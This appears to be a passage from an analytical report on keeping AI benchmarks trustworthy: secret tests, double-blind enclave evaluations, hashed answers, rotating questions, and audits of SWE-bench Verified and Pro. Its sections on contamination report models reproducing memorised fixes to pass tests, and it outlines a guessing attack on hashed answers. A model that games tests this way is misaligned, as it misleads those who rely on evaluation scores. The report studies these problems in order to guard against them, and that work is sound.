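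In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. They found that the site let a few companies test unreleased versions in private and withhold the results they didn't like, and that Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Visitors made up the questions as they went along, so nobody could have leaked them in advance, but companies could still report results selectively. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had submitted its own models to the Arena and competes with the companies they criticise. They disclosed this, and they asked the Arena to publish every result and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

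In the same study, raising the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test built from similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%. Familiarity with the kind of question was enough to double the win rate, though some of the gain may be real skill at answering what people ask chatbots.

The statistical remedy for selective reporting is to choose the best version on one set of questions and report its score on another. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes doing this repeatedly, with a new random split each time, so that the reported score doesn't depend on one lucky split. Kaggle has used a simple version of this method for years, so its competitions are the best available record of how well hidden tests remain reliable under repeated use.

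### How Kaggle's hidden tests held up

In a typical Kaggle competition, participants submit predictions for the whole test set, but the leaderboard uses only part of it while the competition is running. The hidden remainder decides the final ranking, and participants don't know which items belong to it. If they have overfitted to the leaderboard, they should score higher on the leaderboard part than on the hidden part. Since the split is usually random, the two parts are equally difficult, so this comparison avoids the problem that made results on the new ImageNet photographs hard to interpret.

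Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), made the comparison for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In almost all of them, scores on the two parts rose together. One competition with more than 35,000 submissions showed no large effect. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the gaps were somewhat larger but typically still below one point of accuracy. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, though too little to matter for most purposes.

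The exceptions mostly had very small tests or a split that wasn't random. One competition decided its final ranking on 100 items. Another used brain recordings from only seven people, and the organisers split the data by person. Roelofs and colleagues cautiously suggest that 10,000 items is a reasonable minimum for protection against this kind of overfitting.

Little went wrong in practice, even though a few hundred random answer sheets can do a lot of damage in theory. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that participants who keep a change only when it clearly improves their score are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Incentives probably matter too. The prize depends on the part of the test that gives no feedback, so a team that games the leaderboard ranks high for a few weeks and then drops in the final ranking. In terms of the earlier formula, the stakes attached to the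 leaderboard score are close to zero.

Many AI benchmarks don't separate the score developers receive from the one they advertise. The Kaggle record is therefore good evidence that ordinary tuning rarely overfits a large hidden test, but weak evidence about a company determined to raise its score.

Private AI tests can also be much smaller than 10,000 items. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition on the ARC-AGI puzzles, had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. Random guessing fails on those puzzles, so the attack with yes/no sheets does not apply, but selecting the best of many entries can still inflate the top score. A system that can solve half of all such puzzles will score 50% on average on a sample of 100, with a standard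 deviation of 5 points, so the luckiest of many similar entries can look like a breakthrough.

### Secret questions with a public purpose

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a long record of testing with hidden data. Companies submit face recognition algorithms, and NIST runs them all in the same environment on images the companies have never seen. It often keeps the images secret after the evaluation. NIST publishes the results, including two standard error rates, one for accepting two different people as the same person and one for failing to match two images of the same person. It has also reported on demographic bias in the algorithms.

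Truong and colleagues regard NIST's secret test as the gold standard for face recognition. They base this on NIST's procedures and neutrality, and don't compare the companies' results with accuracy measured elsewhere. Their case is therefore better evidence that a secret test can keep people's trust than that this one has prevented gaming. NIST also has the advantage of running the software itself, while people testing a language model often have to send their questions to the developer's servers.

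Scale AI, which supplies training data and also evaluates models, has applied a similar approach to language models. Its SEAL leaderboards use unpublished questions written by experts and exclude models that may already have seen them. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, study individual mistakes or check that no question has leaked. Truong and colleagues add that the training data Scale sells may resemble its test questions, which would give its clients an advantage even without a leak. This is a suspicion about incentives, and they don't measure how large the advantage might be.

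One proposal is for organisers to keep a benchmark's content secret but publish its design. The content consists of the questions, the answers and the rules that turn responses into a final score. The design covers what the benchmark claims to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal follows the example of the SAT, the American college entrance test. The College Board guards the questions in current use but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a university can judge whether the test suits its purposes without seeing those questions.

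Economic theory gives some support to keeping tests private. Truong and colleagues review several models in which developers put less effort into gaming a test when they are uncertain about its details, such as the questions or the weight of each part of the score. They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the assumptions. Openness can be better when effort aimed at the test also improves the underlying ability, because developers then know what to improve.

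Scoring rules are hard to classify as either content or design. The paper treats them as content, which should be secret, and criticises Chatbot Arena for using a public formula that developers can optimise for. Elsewhere it lists scoring criteria among the things organisers should publish to earn trust. Both views have some merit. A score of 71 means little to a buyer who doesn't know whether it is a share of correct answers or a weighted average of ten subjects, but a developer who knows the weights can concentrate on the subjects that count most.

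Developers can also use a published design to work out what to practise. SAT preparation courses are a large industry, and none of them needs the secret questions. The proposal therefore protects against memorised answers but does little to stop practice on the test's format. However, outsiders who know what a test is supposed to measure can build an audit test in a different format and compare the results.

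The main drawback of a private benchmark is that outsiders must trust the organiser to find and admit its faults. Researchers who doubt a public benchmark can rerun it, read the questions and publish a list of errors, as OpenAI did when it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. With a private benchmark, outsiders also cannot reproduce a surprising result to check whether it comes from the model or from a scoring mistake. Some researchers conclude that everything should be open and that organisers should deal with contamination by adding new material. For this reason, Stanford's HELM, a broad evaluation of language models, publishes nearly all its questions and model responses, even though developers can then train on them.

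### A study that found no benefit from secrecy

The most direct evidence against private tests seems to come from Akhtar and colleagues. Of the 60 benchmarks in their study of saturation, 29 were highly saturated, and private benchmarks did no better than public ones. Their explanation, which fits the evidence from schools, is that developers can optimise for a familiar kind of question even if no questions leak. They warn benchmark creators not to rely on hidden questions alone as a long-term defence. But the study is weak evidence about privacy because of its sample, its outcome and its index.

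Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and 29 of the 60 were saturated. If privacy made no difference, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the four private benchmarks would be saturated. So in a simple count of saturated benchmarks, even the best possible outcome for private tests would have missed the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. And if privacy cut the rate of saturation from 50% to 25%, which would be a large benefit, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study also fitted a regression accounting for several benchmark properties and found no reliable effect of privacy, but that analysis relies on the same four private benchmarks.

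Saturation is also the wrong measure of whether a defence against gaming works, because models that have really mastered the skills it tests will saturate a secret test too. Gaming can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If five developers have equally capable models and only one model was trained on the test questions, its score will stand out, and the benchmark will seem to separate the top models well.

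The index that Akhtar and colleagues use to measure saturation depends heavily on a technical choice. It compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in that gap. If the two scores are s₁ and s₅, then

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}}}, \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2},$$

where n is the number of questions. An index near 1 means that the top models are practically tied. Ordinary sampling theory would set the exponent α to 1. The default in the study is 0.5, which replaces the number of questions with its square root. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to dominate the results.

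If the best model on a 500-question benchmark scores 80% and the fifth-best scores 77%, setting α = 0.5 gives an effective test size of about 22 questions. The uncertainty in the gap is then 12.3 points, R is 0.24, and the index is 0.94, which the study classes as very high saturation. With α = 1, the uncertainty is 2.6 points, R is 1.16, and the index is 0.26, which is classed as low.

The lower figure may also be wrong. A gap of 3 points with an uncertainty of 2.6 is well within what chance could produce, so the two models are indistinguishable by the study's own statistical test, even at full sample size. Yet saturation is low according to the index. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions and probably do badly on many of the same ones. A question-by-question comparison, like the one in the Ladder, would usually be more precise.

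Akhtar and colleagues checked how much the exponent matters. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five classes, so the count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks is sensitive to the choice of α.

The study reports that benchmarks with more questions are less saturated, and recommends larger tests. Part of this relationship is built into the index's formula, because a larger n makes R larger and the index smaller even if the models' scores stay exactly the same. Larger tests are still a good idea for other reasons. More questions weaken the majority-vote attack and reduce the role of luck in picking the best of many versions, and the Kaggle competitions that held up well tended to have larger tests.

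To find out whether secrecy reduces gaming, researchers would have to measure how much lower models score on an audit test than on a benchmark of the same ability. They would then have to compare that drop between private and public benchmarks of about the same age.

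## Can a test be kept secret from the company whose model takes it?

Most people use the leading commercial models over the internet, by sending questions to the developer's servers, where the model runs. A tester who does the same has to send the developer every question on the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Blind Evals* that the questions arrive in plain text, so the developer can store them and, by accident or on purpose, train its next model on them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a tester can download the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model privately.

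The developer of a commercial model could lend its weights to the tester instead. But weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a copy of them is all anyone needs to have the model. Trask and colleagues know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's weights in readable form to keep a benchmark secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, since each side needs something the other has good reason to hide. The tester also needs to know which exact version of the model answered, because a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another.

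### Promises not to keep the questions

To keep a test secret, testers usually rely on a zero-data-retention agreement, in which the developer promises not to store their questions or the model's replies. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, which announces Google DeepMind's alternative, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write that such promises and the contracts behind them "have long kept external test prompts confidential".

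The company may well delete the test questions, but a tester can't check, because a server that deletes a question returns the same answer as one that keeps it. An engineer may switch on a log to trace a fault and forget about it, and the logged questions may end up in a training set without anyone intending it. A contract lets the tester sue, but only after discovering the leak, and probes for memorised questions miss many cases. But Trask and colleagues don't cite any leak under such an agreement, so the risk could be small.

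### Who could see FrontierMath

Sometimes a developer has the questions because it paid for them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems produced by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, it didn't disclose OpenAI's funding because their agreement required OpenAI's permission to do so. OpenAI gave permission before it announced its o3 model. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or could see them. Many of the contributors hadn't known about these arrangements.

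After criticism, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show anyone else the problems and solutions.

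OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath test and its answers, and outsiders had to trust that it would not train on them. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an exchange in which Epoch AI described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not do so, and a commenter urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. OpenAI denied using the problems to develop o3 or its predecessor, o1.

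The holdout set was meant to make such trust unnecessary, but Epoch AI was still finalising it in January 2025. Only the solutions stay secret, because OpenAI receives the 50 problem statements. A company that can hire mathematicians could work out the solutions, or write practice problems that resemble the statements. Scores on so few problems are also noisy. If a model solves 25% of the benchmark, its score on 50 fresh problems will vary by about 6 points by chance. A drop of about 13 points on the holdout set would be good evidence that access had helped, but a smaller drop could easily be chance.

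Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsors publicly without being asked. These changes help readers judge a score, but they did not change OpenAI's ownership or access. Our World in Data, which charts FrontierMath scores, now mentions OpenAI's funding in its description of the benchmark and says that only 12 of the problems are public.

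### Why ARC has a semi-private set

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, sorts its tasks by how much exposure it will accept. Anyone can download the public tasks. A small number of trusted people can see the private ones, which decide the final ranking in the foundation's annual contest. According to the contest page, *ARC Prize 2025*, programs that take the private test get no internet access. This stops them from sending the tasks anywhere, but it also excludes GPT, Claude and every other model that runs only on its developer's servers.

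The foundation therefore keeps a semi-private set for testing hosted models. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, the semi-private and private sets have 120 tasks each, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The testing policy in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified* requires every company whose model takes the semi-private test to agree to zero data retention. The foundation calls the set semi-private because it accepts that some tasks may leak anyway. Such a leak would not expose the tasks in the fully private set.

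To detect leaks, the ARC Prize Foundation compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model may do better on those. If the gap narrows over the years, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. In 2024, the foundation's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that the program that won a 2020 contest solved 39% of the public tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones, while a newer entry by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt solved 42% and 43%. The public tasks in that version are somewhat easier, but a difference in difficulty alone would probably have lowered both programs' scores on the semi-private tasks.

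This method becomes less useful as models improve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* page lists five models from October and November 2026 with 98.5% on the first version of the benchmark. A model at that level can't score more than 1.5 points higher on the public tasks, so the gap will be tiny whether the hidden tasks have leaked or the model has mastered the puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, the foundation accepts community submissions only if the two scores are within 3 points. But with only 120 tasks, luck alone can easily move a score by 4 or 5 points. Matching the difficulty of the sets reduces this somewhat, but a 3-point gap is still weak evidence about any single program.

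The arrangement also depends on developers being willing to delete the questions. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models and began storing all their prompts and replies for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on one of these models, Claude Fable 5, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

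Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, and the foundation's results now include Claude Fable 5.2. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the change to pressure from business customers. Customers with confidential data want the same promise as testers and have far more bargaining power. But a developer can withdraw that promise whenever its priorities change.

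### Running the test in a sealed computer

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot that was meant to replace most of this trust with hardware. The partners were OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software; AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI companies; MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks; and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The five organisations called the method double-blind evaluation, because the developer can't see the questions and the tester can't see the weights.

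The test runs in a secure enclave, which is a protected part of a computer. The computer's processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the cloud company that owns the computer can't read it. The processor creates the encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.

Before sending anything to the enclave, each party needs to know what software is running there. In a process called attestation, the processor calculates a hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. It signs this hash with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone verify the signature. If the source code is public and anyone can rebuild the same software from it, outsiders can check which program the fingerprint belongs to.

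An enclave normally protects one customer from the cloud company. In a double-blind test, it must also protect two customers from each other, so both must approve all the code before it runs. Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure.

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
2. Both parties request the signed hash and check that the expected software is running.
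3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party can supply a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise with.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The tester uploads the questions and the evaluation code.
5. Each party reads the other's code and approves or rejects it.
6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

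When the parties review each other's code, they can black out passages to protect trade secrets, provided that the hidden code uses only operations from an approved list. The list contains simple steps, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and nothing that can send data, including the test questions, over a network. A program checks the hidden passages against the list, so the tester can approve the code without reading all of it.

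### What happened in the pilot

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in an older Google family. AVERI tested it on prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. These prompts are meant to elicit help with things such as weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

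AVERI alone decrypted and graded the responses in its test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account of the pilot, reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential assessment and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot is therefore evidence that the procedure can work, but it doesn't show how safe the model is or whether secrecy changed its score.

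Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%, according to NVIDIA's measurements of its own chips, which Trask and colleagues cite. Most of the effort went into negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, which people have to do. This work is a serious obstacle for a small benchmark team that wants to test 20 models a year, though standard contracts and reusable code could reduce it for later tests.

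The pilot's protection was weaker than the design allows. Google's engineers would have had to rewrite too much of the software to run the model entirely on open-source components, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither inspect nor check against the list. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, because Google builds it with private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

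These weaknesses matter more because Google both supplied the cloud service and developed the model being tested. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude against the user. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical details support only the claim that Google couldn't see them without subverting its own cloud services or hiding something in the code that nobody else had inspected. This is still better than a promise to delete the questions, because they never pass through Google's ordinary servers and logs, where an accidental leak would be most likely. A tester worried about deliberate cheating would do better to rent the enclave from a different company.

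Attestation shows what software is running in the enclave, but the tester still has to trust that the weights loaded into it are those of the model the company sells. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, proposes to close this gap by running audits in enclaves and letting users verify that they are talking to a model that passed.

Scale is the other open problem. A 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The 2026 pilot used a confidential model and confidential prompts, but everything still fitted on one graphics chip. The largest models need many chips working together, which Trask and colleagues leave for future work. NIST, a US government agency, announced a joint research project with OpenMined in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March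 2026).

### Publishing a fingerprint of the answers

Hashes also have a simpler use, called a hash commitment, which needs no special hardware. Before testing any models, an organiser can add a long random string to the file of questions and publish the hash of the result. After retiring the test, the organiser publishes the file and the string so that anyone can recalculate the hash. If it matches, the organiser didn't change the questions after seeing the scores. A hash commitment doesn't hide the questions from a developer whose servers receive them.

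*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes a way to publish a test without its answers, by publishing hashes of them instead. This is meant to measure models' knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, without publishing a guide to them. Experts write questions, hash the answers and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. Other experts then answer the questions and hash their answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree, which lets the auditor check the quality of the answers without reading them. Developers then hash their model's answers and look for matches with the published hashes.

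Suppose one of the questions is "What is the capital of Mongolia?" The published hash combines the question with the answer "Ulaanbaatar". A model that gives this answer gets the point because it produces the same hash, but the older spelling "Ulan Bator" produces a completely different hash and gets nothing. The method therefore suits questions with one short, unambiguous answer, and can't grade an essay or a computer program.

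Short answers are easy to guess, however. If the answer is a capital city, an attacker can hash each of the world's roughly 200 capitals until the result matches. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hashing method that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. Trying every capital would still take little more than three hours, and a yes/no question would take two minutes. With 100,000 candidate answers, such as a list of chemicals, the search would take 69 days on one core but only 100 minutes on 1,000 cores. Including the question in the hash forces the attacker to start again for each question, but doesn't slow the search for any one answer.

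A long random string would prevent guessing if the organiser kept it secret, as in an ordinary hash commitment. But developers then couldn't check their own answers, which is the purpose of a hashmark. Language models make guessing easier because they can put the most likely answers first. If the right answer is among a model's first 100 guesses, the attacker will find it in under two hours on a single core. The questions are also public, so a developer can pay experts to answer them, as with the FrontierMath holdout set.

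### Secret questions on a familiar subject

Even perfect secrecy doesn't stop a developer from practising for a test, as schools did for Test B. Google, for example, could train a model on its own prompts about weapons and self-harm, which might make the model safer in general or only teach it to refuse requests that look like test prompts. Running the test in an enclave doesn't show which of these happened, whether the questions measure safety well, or whether the grading is sound. If the tester's answer key is wrong, the enclave will calculate the wrong score.

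The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 improved much more over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on these games than on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. In one Witness game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits a model that has trained on many games of the same type, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

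## Does replacing the tests regularly work?

Rotation, or replacing a test's questions, limits how long a leaked answer stays useful. Some organisers continually add newly published questions, and others plan to write a new secret set at fixed intervals. But most organisers keep a test until it fails and then switch to another.

### Questions with a date

LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, records each problem's publication date, so a tester can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. Including older problems can inflate a score. One of DeepSeek's early coding models did far worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode published from September 2023 onward than on earlier ones, while some other models' scores changed much less. All the models faced the same problems, so harder new problems can't explain the whole difference. *Uncheatable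 Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) cites similar findings for mathematics but adds that a recent date doesn't guarantee that a question is new to the model.

The dates help only while new problems keep coming. As of July 2026, the latest public release of LiveCodeBench ended with problems from April 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. It contained 1,055 problems from two years. A model whose training data runs to the end of 2025 could have seen all of them, so for that model the benchmark is an ordinary public test.

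The scores have also stopped separating the best models. Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first on its *LiveCodeBench* (2026) page with 90.5%, and the next two models are about one point behind. On a test of roughly 1,000 problems, chance alone moves a score of 90% by about a point. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models. Nobody can use the problems' release dates to tell whether the top models have mastered the problems or remember them, because even the newest problems are old enough that the models may have trained on them.

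The cloud company Nebius has kept SWE-rebench going with software that continuously collects issues (bug reports and feature requests) from the code-sharing site GitHub, together with the changes that resolved them. In *SWE-rebench*, Nebius promises frequent updates and marks possible contamination by comparing task dates with model release dates. The updates were monthly at first. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* reports that by the spring of 2026 Nebius had moved to larger batches, the first of which had 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. In June, Andriushchenko (2026) published a collection of 860 tasks, still sorted by month, in *swe-rebench/swe-rebench-leaderboard*.

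Results from the first two months of 2026 show why small batches cause trouble. AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of the 48 tasks in January, and its *SWE-rebench* gives 65.3% for the 57 tasks in February. GLM-5 rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. The five models in both reports gained 15 points on average, although the models themselves had not changed. February's tasks may have been easier, and Nebius had also replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on how much text a model could keep in view. Plotting these scores as a trend would have wrongly suggested a large gain in ability.

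Larger batches reduce the noise. If a model can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 48 of them has a standard error of about 7 points, compared with just under 5 on 110. But the questions in a larger batch are older, on average, by the time anyone uses them.

Top models' scores are more spread out on SWE-rebench than on SWE-bench Verified, an older public benchmark of the same kind, but this is weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models were 1.3 points apart on Verified and nearly six points apart on the fresh tasks, and takes the difference as a sign of contamination. But six points on 57 tasks is only three or four tasks. Scores also bunch together when a test has little room left at the top, whether or not the models were trained on the answers.

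LiveBench covers more subjects and takes questions from recent mathematics contests, research papers and news articles, among other sources. According to the abstract of *LiveBench*, its team updates the questions monthly and releases harder tasks over time. Epoch AI describes a looser schedule of periodic releases, each with a fixed set of tasks. Fixing the set makes sense because two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions. But the LiveBench team also publishes its questions and answers, so each release starts to leak as soon as it is out.

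One way to get a steady supply of test material is to ask no questions at all. Tan and colleagues collect newly published fiction, news, code, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and measure how well a model predicts each successive piece of text. If the model gives the actual text a probability p, an ideal compression program guided by the model could store it in −log₂ p bits. Dividing this by the text's original size gives the compression rate:

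$$\text{compression rate} = 100 \times \frac{-\log_2 p}{8 \times \text{number of bytes}}.$$

A lower rate means better prediction. In July 2026, the team tested 80 models on 7,000 samples, and the best of the 25 in their main table, Gemma-4-31B, had a rate of 6%. Collecting text takes little effort, and the team can run all the models again on each new collection, so it never has to compare scores from different months. But testers need the probabilities that the model assigns, and the method suits base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. A customer who wants working software cares about prediction only indirectly. Among today's models, the rates correlate closely with scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, but that correlation might weaken if developers began to compete on compression.

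### A secret refresh every six months

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in programming languages that hardly anyone uses, such as Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript but at most 11.2% in any of the five unusual languages. Companies have little commercial reason to train models on such languages, which should limit gaming, at least until the benchmark becomes famous enough to make training for it worthwhile.

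Sharma and Chopra don't expect this protection to last, so they committed to refreshing the test every six months. Each time, they plan to write at least 40 new secret problems, possibly add another language, and rerun every listed model on the old and new problems together. They will keep the earlier results and add the new ones to them. The first refresh was due on 1 November 2026, so at most one has been completed.

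Rerunning every model avoids the false jumps seen on SWE-rebench, as long as developers keep their old models available. A flaw in the plan is that the leaderboard will combine public and private problems into one score, which can hide memorisation that separate scores would reveal. A model that had memorised the 80 public problems and could solve none of 40 new ones would still score 67%.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

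The best-documented case of replacing a benchmark after it failed comes from coding. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real issues in 12 Python projects on GitHub. The model receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The projects' programmers wrote those tests to check their own fixes, and many of the tests reject other correct solutions.

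OpenAI tried to repair SWE-bench by having experts review 1,699 of its tasks, with three people on each, and keeping 500. It released the result, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and developers came to routinely report scores on it when announcing new models. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test explained the slowdown.

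OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts and gave each one to at least six experienced engineers. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For one task, the description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

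The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose to check, which were ones its model found hard. Even so, OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks among the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task and failed these 82 would score about 84%, and the best score was already within about three points of that. At least part of the apparent slowdown in AI progress came from scores nearing this limit.

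Models could pass faulty tests if they had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, although the task description did not make this clear. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting was added in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash returned the exact fix and wording from the task description.

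OpenAI published examples of this but no rate, so nobody can calculate the total inflation. For GPT-5.2, a rough guess is 6.2 points, which assumes it solved all 31 tasks from memory. The true figure could be lower, because some of those solutions may have been lucky guesses, or higher, because memory may also have helped on tasks that were merely difficult.

### Eight months of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same and use SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had switched its public dashboard to the new test. OpenAI recommended Pro because it seemed less contaminated. Under the same kind of questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of having memorised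 it, and none produced a complete fix word for word.

But Pro shared Verified's other weakness, because its makers had also taken tasks and tests automatically from the history of software projects. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers working in parallel, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

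The audit doesn't show that the 57-point rise was mostly an illusion. The faulty tasks were equally faulty throughout, so their presence alone can't make a score rise. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they contributed at most 30 points, and that much only if the early model failed all of them and the later one passed them all. At least 27 points therefore came from tasks that OpenAI did not judge to be broken.

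Some of the rest did not come from sound work. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks are usable, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14.4 percentage points. Part of this can be explained by tests that check too little and so accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. This leaves at least 5 points from tasks that were unfairly strict, vague or misleading, or about 4 points using the agents' lower counts. A model might pass such a task by remembering the original fix or by guessing what a programmer would have done. The reviewers may also have been too severe in calling some tasks broken.

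So the audit gives a minimum for suspicious passes and for gains on apparently sound tasks, but it can't show how much of the 57 points came from gaming and how much from capability. The 27 points may partly reflect memorised solutions, practice on similar tasks and better scaffolding, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. Nebius says scaffolding heavily influences results. The only direct evidence of gaming on Pro is the traces of memory, which OpenAI called rare without giving a number.

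### Paying experts to write the questions

In June 2026, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark called FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 programmers wrote 150 tasks for open-source projects they help to run, rather than relying on tasks and tests collected by software. The benchmark is meant to test whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, not merely whether it works. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion classed as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

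The programmers had to test their own tasks, first by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, which exposes criteria that are too lax, and then with a correct but unusual one, which exposes criteria that are too strict. Cognition calculates that FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81% less often than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't check this as they could check Verified and Pro.

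The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1. The comparison is rough because the versions may differ. However, memorised fixes are unlikely to explain gains on unpublished tasks with newly written criteria, so some of the progress that public benchmarks recorded in 2026 was probably real.

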